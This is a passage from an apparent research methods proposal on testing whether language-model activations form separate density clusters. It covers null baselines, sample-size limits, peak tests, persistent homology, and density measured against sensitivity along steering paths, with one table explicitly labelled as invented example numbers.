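| Random vectors with natural lengths | The distribution of lengths | All information in the directions |
| Coordinates shuffled across samples | The values that each coordinate takes | Correlations between coordinates |
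| Gaussian with the same mean and covariance | Means, variances and correlations | Clusters, curves and other non-Gaussian structure |
| Same token, position and prompt template | Differences in meaning | Differences due to the word, its place and the wording |

If a model reacts as strongly to a random vector of natural length as to a midpoint between two families, the midpoint's length can't explain the reaction, and its location isn't special either. Researchers have to match lengths separately in every layer and model because lengths vary widely. Over the five layers that *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) examined, the average activation length grew by a factor of 3.1 in GPT-J and 8.8 in a Llama model. At each of these layers, activations in GPT-J and Pythia were about 5 to 20 times as long as those in Llama.

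Shuffling the coordinates keeps the few very large ones at their usual size, so a difference from the shuffled vectors has to come from how coordinates vary together. A difference from the Gaussian could come from clusters but need not, as with the barriers between natural activations. The Gaussian also tends to have a much higher intrinsic dimension than real activations, which makes neighbour-based density estimates less reliable for it. The test for a gap therefore also compares valleys between families with valleys inside one family.

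How similar two models appear can depend on the choice of null. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) compares six-dimensional subspaces from different model families and finds an overlap of 0.698. The models look strikingly alike against a null that shuffles the words, which gives an overlap of 0.025, but much less so against one that keeps the size of each word's displacement and randomises only its direction, which gives 0.636. The second null leaves only about 9% of the observed overlap unexplained.

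The null used in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) would have a similar problem as a test of claim (c). The paper reorders the coordinates of the activations separately for each experimental condition. Reordering them separately for each family would preserve the distances within a family and break its alignment with the others. But it would also move the large coordinates that all activations share to different positions in each family, so overlap caused only by those coordinates would seem to exceed chance.

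The null data should also go through every selection step that the real data does. In *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026), coordinates associated with a behaviour scored 0.958 on one measure of agreement between models, and randomly chosen coordinates scored 0.495. The random score was high partly because the procedure kept the best of four results.

Holding the token, position and template fixed matters because each can produce clusters by itself. Cacioli averaged the activations for each number from 4 to 20 over several sentences. In all six models, the difference between two numbers' logarithms matched the distance between their activations more closely when he added a fixed step between 9 and 10. A similar step appeared between 99 and 100. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, adding this step raised the correlation with the observed distances by 0.319 on average, compared with 0.017 for a step at 150.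 Cold and hot temperatures, which differ in category but not in number of digits, showed no comparable effect.

The extra step therefore seems to come from how people write numbers, not from a concept of small and large numbers. Holding the number of tokens fixed would not have removed it, because "9" and "10" are each a single token in Llama 3. Spelling the numbers out as "nine" and "ten" would be a better test.

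Position can have an even stronger effect. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), researchers inserted each of 100 concepts into a model's activations at one of ten positions in a prompt. From a certain layer on, the activations at the last token formed ten clusters, one for each position. An analyst who didn't know about the positions might have mistaken these clusters for ten families of concepts.

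*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) found that traces of how GPT-2 Small processed its prompts clustered by broad type of template, while those of Pythia-160M clustered by finer differences in wording. The study should therefore use many templates and compare families only within the same template.

For topics, researchers can hold all three constant by comparing, for example, the word "the" at position 50 in biology and chemistry texts. For weekdays and cities, the words necessarily differ, so researchers can match only their frequency, number of tokens and surrounding sentence.

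### How much data a gap needs

A larger sample shortens the distances between neighbours only slowly (see the section on curved families). With N activations of intrinsic dimension d, the distance to the 16th neighbour is proportional to N^(−1/d). In 15 dimensions, halving that distance takes 2¹⁵, or about 33,000, times as much data. Increasing the sample from a million activations to the billion that Luo and colleagues used to train their diffusion models shortens the distance by only 37%.

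This limits how thin a gap the study can detect. Suppose activations fill a 15-dimensional region evenly except for an empty sheet running through it. Consider a ball centred on a point in the middle of the sheet, with the neighbour distance as its radius. If the sheet's thickness is a tenth of the radius, the sheet takes up 16% of the ball's volume, and the estimated density hardly falls. If its thickness is half the radius, it takes up 68%.

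In a sample of a million activations from a round Gaussian cloud in 15 dimensions, the 16th-nearest neighbour of a point at the centre, where activations are densest, is about 1.35 standard deviations away. An empty sheet through the centre would have to be about 0.7 standard deviations thick to remove two-thirds of the volume within that distance. With a billion activations, 0.4 would be enough. If regions of activation space meet at thin borders, as the experiments on sensitivity suggest, a density study could miss any gaps there.

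A failure to find a valley is evidence against claim (d) only if the study could have found one. Researchers can check this by generating artificial data with the same dimension and sample size as the real data, cutting gaps of known width into it and running the same analysis. They should also vary the range over which they estimate the dimension, as Doimo does by using more distant neighbours.

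Narrower prompts reduce the dimension and make gaps easier to see, but the result applies only to those prompts. Bhalla and colleagues, for example, took all the activations for their concept manifolds at the last token of an input, in one layer of one model. Such a sample can show a concept's shape clearly, but not whether ordinary text fills the space around it.

### Other ways to look for a gap

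Density-peak clustering is the most direct test of claim (d), but its estimates depend on the intrinsic dimension. Another method with different weaknesses would make the result more convincing.

**Mixture likelihood.** Researchers could fit mixtures like those of Shafran and colleagues to some documents and compute the average of ln p(x) on others. If a mixture of many Gaussians predicts new activations better than one Gaussian does, the activations don't form a single Gaussian, but there may still be no gap between families. For points spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average log density is 0 under the true distribution and −0.18 under the best single Gaussian. A mixture of several overlapping Gaussians can close most of that difference, although the points have no gap. A mixture also gives a density at every point, so researchers could read off the density along a path between two families,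 which is more useful.

The best-fitting number of clusters is a poor guide to the number of families. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) re-examines a claim that language models' metaphors about time fall into two clusters. Every clustering method it used gave more than two. When a language model labelled the metaphors by content alone, one comparison dominated and many others were rarer.

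**Tests for several peaks.** The dip test compares a sample's cumulative distribution Fₙ, the share of points below each value, with the closest distribution G that has a single peak:

D = min over single-peaked G of [max over x of |Fₙ(x) − G(x)|].

A large D is evidence for more than one peak. The test works only on one-dimensional data, so the researchers would project the activations onto the line between two family averages, which they should compute from a separate half of the data. *critband* (2026), which describes a software package, also covers Silverman's test, which measures how much smoothing it takes to leave a single peak. With very large samples, the size of the dip matters more than its significance, and *Z-Dip* (2025) proposes a correction for distortions that arise in such samples.

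*Measuring and Decomposing Mode Separation via the Canonical Diffusion* (Tolkowsky, Meidler and Zuk, 2026) describes a way to measure the separation between peaks in data with many dimensions. The method simulates a random walk that drifts towards denser regions. When the data has separate peaks, the walk rarely crosses the valleys between them, so its position stays correlated with its starting point for longer. The score is the integral of ρ(τ)², where ρ(τ) is that correlation after time τ, and it equals 1 for a round Gaussian cloud.

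But the score can also rise just because a cloud is elongated. A two-dimensional Gaussian three times as long as it is wide scores about 1.5 by their formula, although it has no valley. Activations are strongly elongated, so the comparison with a covariance-matched Gaussian is essential. Tolkowsky and colleagues also apply the dip test or Silverman's test to each direction they find, because an elongated Gaussian still has a single peak in every direction.

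They tested the method on generated images and a small molecule. Applying it to a language model would require the gradient of the log density, which a diffusion model like Luo and colleagues' can supply. Peak tests seem to be rarely used on language models. *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (2026) describes a plan to apply the dip test and a two-cloud mixture to a model's readouts, but so far reports results only on simulated data.

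**Persistent homology** links all points closer than some distance ε and tracks how the resulting shape changes as ε grows. It counts separate pieces, loops and, in higher dimensions, enclosed voids. Two widely separated families would remain separate pieces over a long range of ε. A loop would be evidence for a ring like the weekday one. *HOLE* (2025) notes that whether a class forms a ring is independent of whether it is separate from the other classes.

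The basic method ignores density, so two clusters of 5,000 activations each count as one piece if a chain of ten closely spaced activations joins them, even though the density between them is much lower. Recent studies have used the method for other purposes. *TIPS* (2026) applies it to the tokens of a single question. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) follows 250 prompts per condition through training, using random subsets of 160 points. In 15 dimensions, neighbours in a set of 160 points are about 1.8 times as far apart as in a set of a million, so only wide gaps would be visible.

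**Distance to natural activations.** A simpler check is to measure how far a synthetic activation is from the nearest natural ones. *Mitigating Manifold Departure* (Zhuang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that process both images and text. It averages the distance to the k nearest activations from normal use and flags any activation whose average exceeds a limit that few normal ones exceed. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) uses only the distance to the kth nearest natural activation, which depends less on a single sample than the distance to the nearest one.

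Neither distance shows whether an unusual activation lies between two clusters or off to one side of both. Both distances can also make a synthetic activation look more natural than a real one. In the 4,096-dimensional Gaussian cloud from an earlier section, two samples are typically 90.5σ apart, but the midpoint of two samples is only about 78σ from the others because it is closer to the centre. The midpoint would pass the check easily, although its length is far outside the normal range.

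### Density and sensitivity on the same path

The study should measure density and sensitivity along the same paths, because a valley in density and a sensitivity boundary can lie in different places. The researchers would use half of the data to find the densest chain of natural activations between two peaks, and the other half to estimate the density at each link. To measure sensitivity at each activation in the chain, they would keep its text fixed, move the activation 1% of the way towards the next one and divide the resulting change in a later layer by the length of the step. They could use circular probes through the same activations to check that changes in the activations' length don't explain the result.

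*Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) can build steering paths from distances between activations or between the model's outputs. The two kinds of path may not pass through the same points, so using separate paths would make the comparison meaningless.

The following numbers are invented. They describe a path from a biology peak to a chemistry peak:

| Position on the path | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
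|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density (% of peak) | 100 | 70 | 15 | 8 | 14 | 72 | 100 |
| Sensitivity (start = 1) | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 3.9 | 1.0 |

The density falls to 8% halfway along, but the model's response there is almost as steady as at the peaks. The response changes abruptly at 0.8, where activations are common. In this example, a gap separates biology from chemistry, but the boundary where the response changes runs through the chemistry cluster. That boundary might separate texts about laboratory procedures from texts about theory. A researcher who measured only sensitivity would probably mistake it for the border between the two fields.

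On a single path, the points of lowest density and highest sensitivity could be far apart by chance, so the researchers would need to test hundreds of paths. For each path, they could record the distance between the two points. As a null, they could pair the density from one path with the sensitivity from another and measure the same distance. If the real distances are no shorter than the null distances, gaps and boundaries are unrelated.

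The same measurements would test a common assumption about steering. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models the damage from steering as growing with distance from the usual activations, but it assumes this relationship instead of measuring density. In the invented example, the assumption would fail at the bottom of the valley.

### Layers, models and training checkpoints

Five depths would cover the main changes within a model: just after the first layer, at one-third, one-half and two-thirds of the way through, and near the end. Shafran and colleagues fitted their mixtures at about one-third and two-thirds. Early layers largely reflect the current word, and the valleys between exam subjects changed in the second half of the network. Results from the last layers should be analyzed separately, because activations there may mostly reflect the token the model is about to produce.

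The study should include at least four model families, such as Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo. Llama's regions tend to follow themes and Gemma's tend to follow individual tokens, so a result from either family alone might not apply to other families. Each family should appear in at least two sizes, including one model with 70 billion parameters or more. Where possible, the study should also compare models that have equally long activation vectors but differ in quality, so that extra dimensions can't explain a clearer separation.

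Checkpoints, the versions of a model saved throughout training, would show when the geometry appears, and they are public for OLMo and Pythia. Measurements should start with the untrained network, where any clusters come from the tokens and the architecture. They could continue at 1%, 10% and 100% of training, and then on a version tuned to follow instructions. Comparing two training runs with different random starting weights would show which results depend on chance.

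Doimo found that an image classifier separated animals from objects early in training and formed peaks for narrower categories later. If language models learn in the same order, a valley between science and sport should appear before one between biology and chemistry. A valley that already exists in the untrained network, or appears in only one of the two runs, would be weak evidence that the model has learned to separate the two families.
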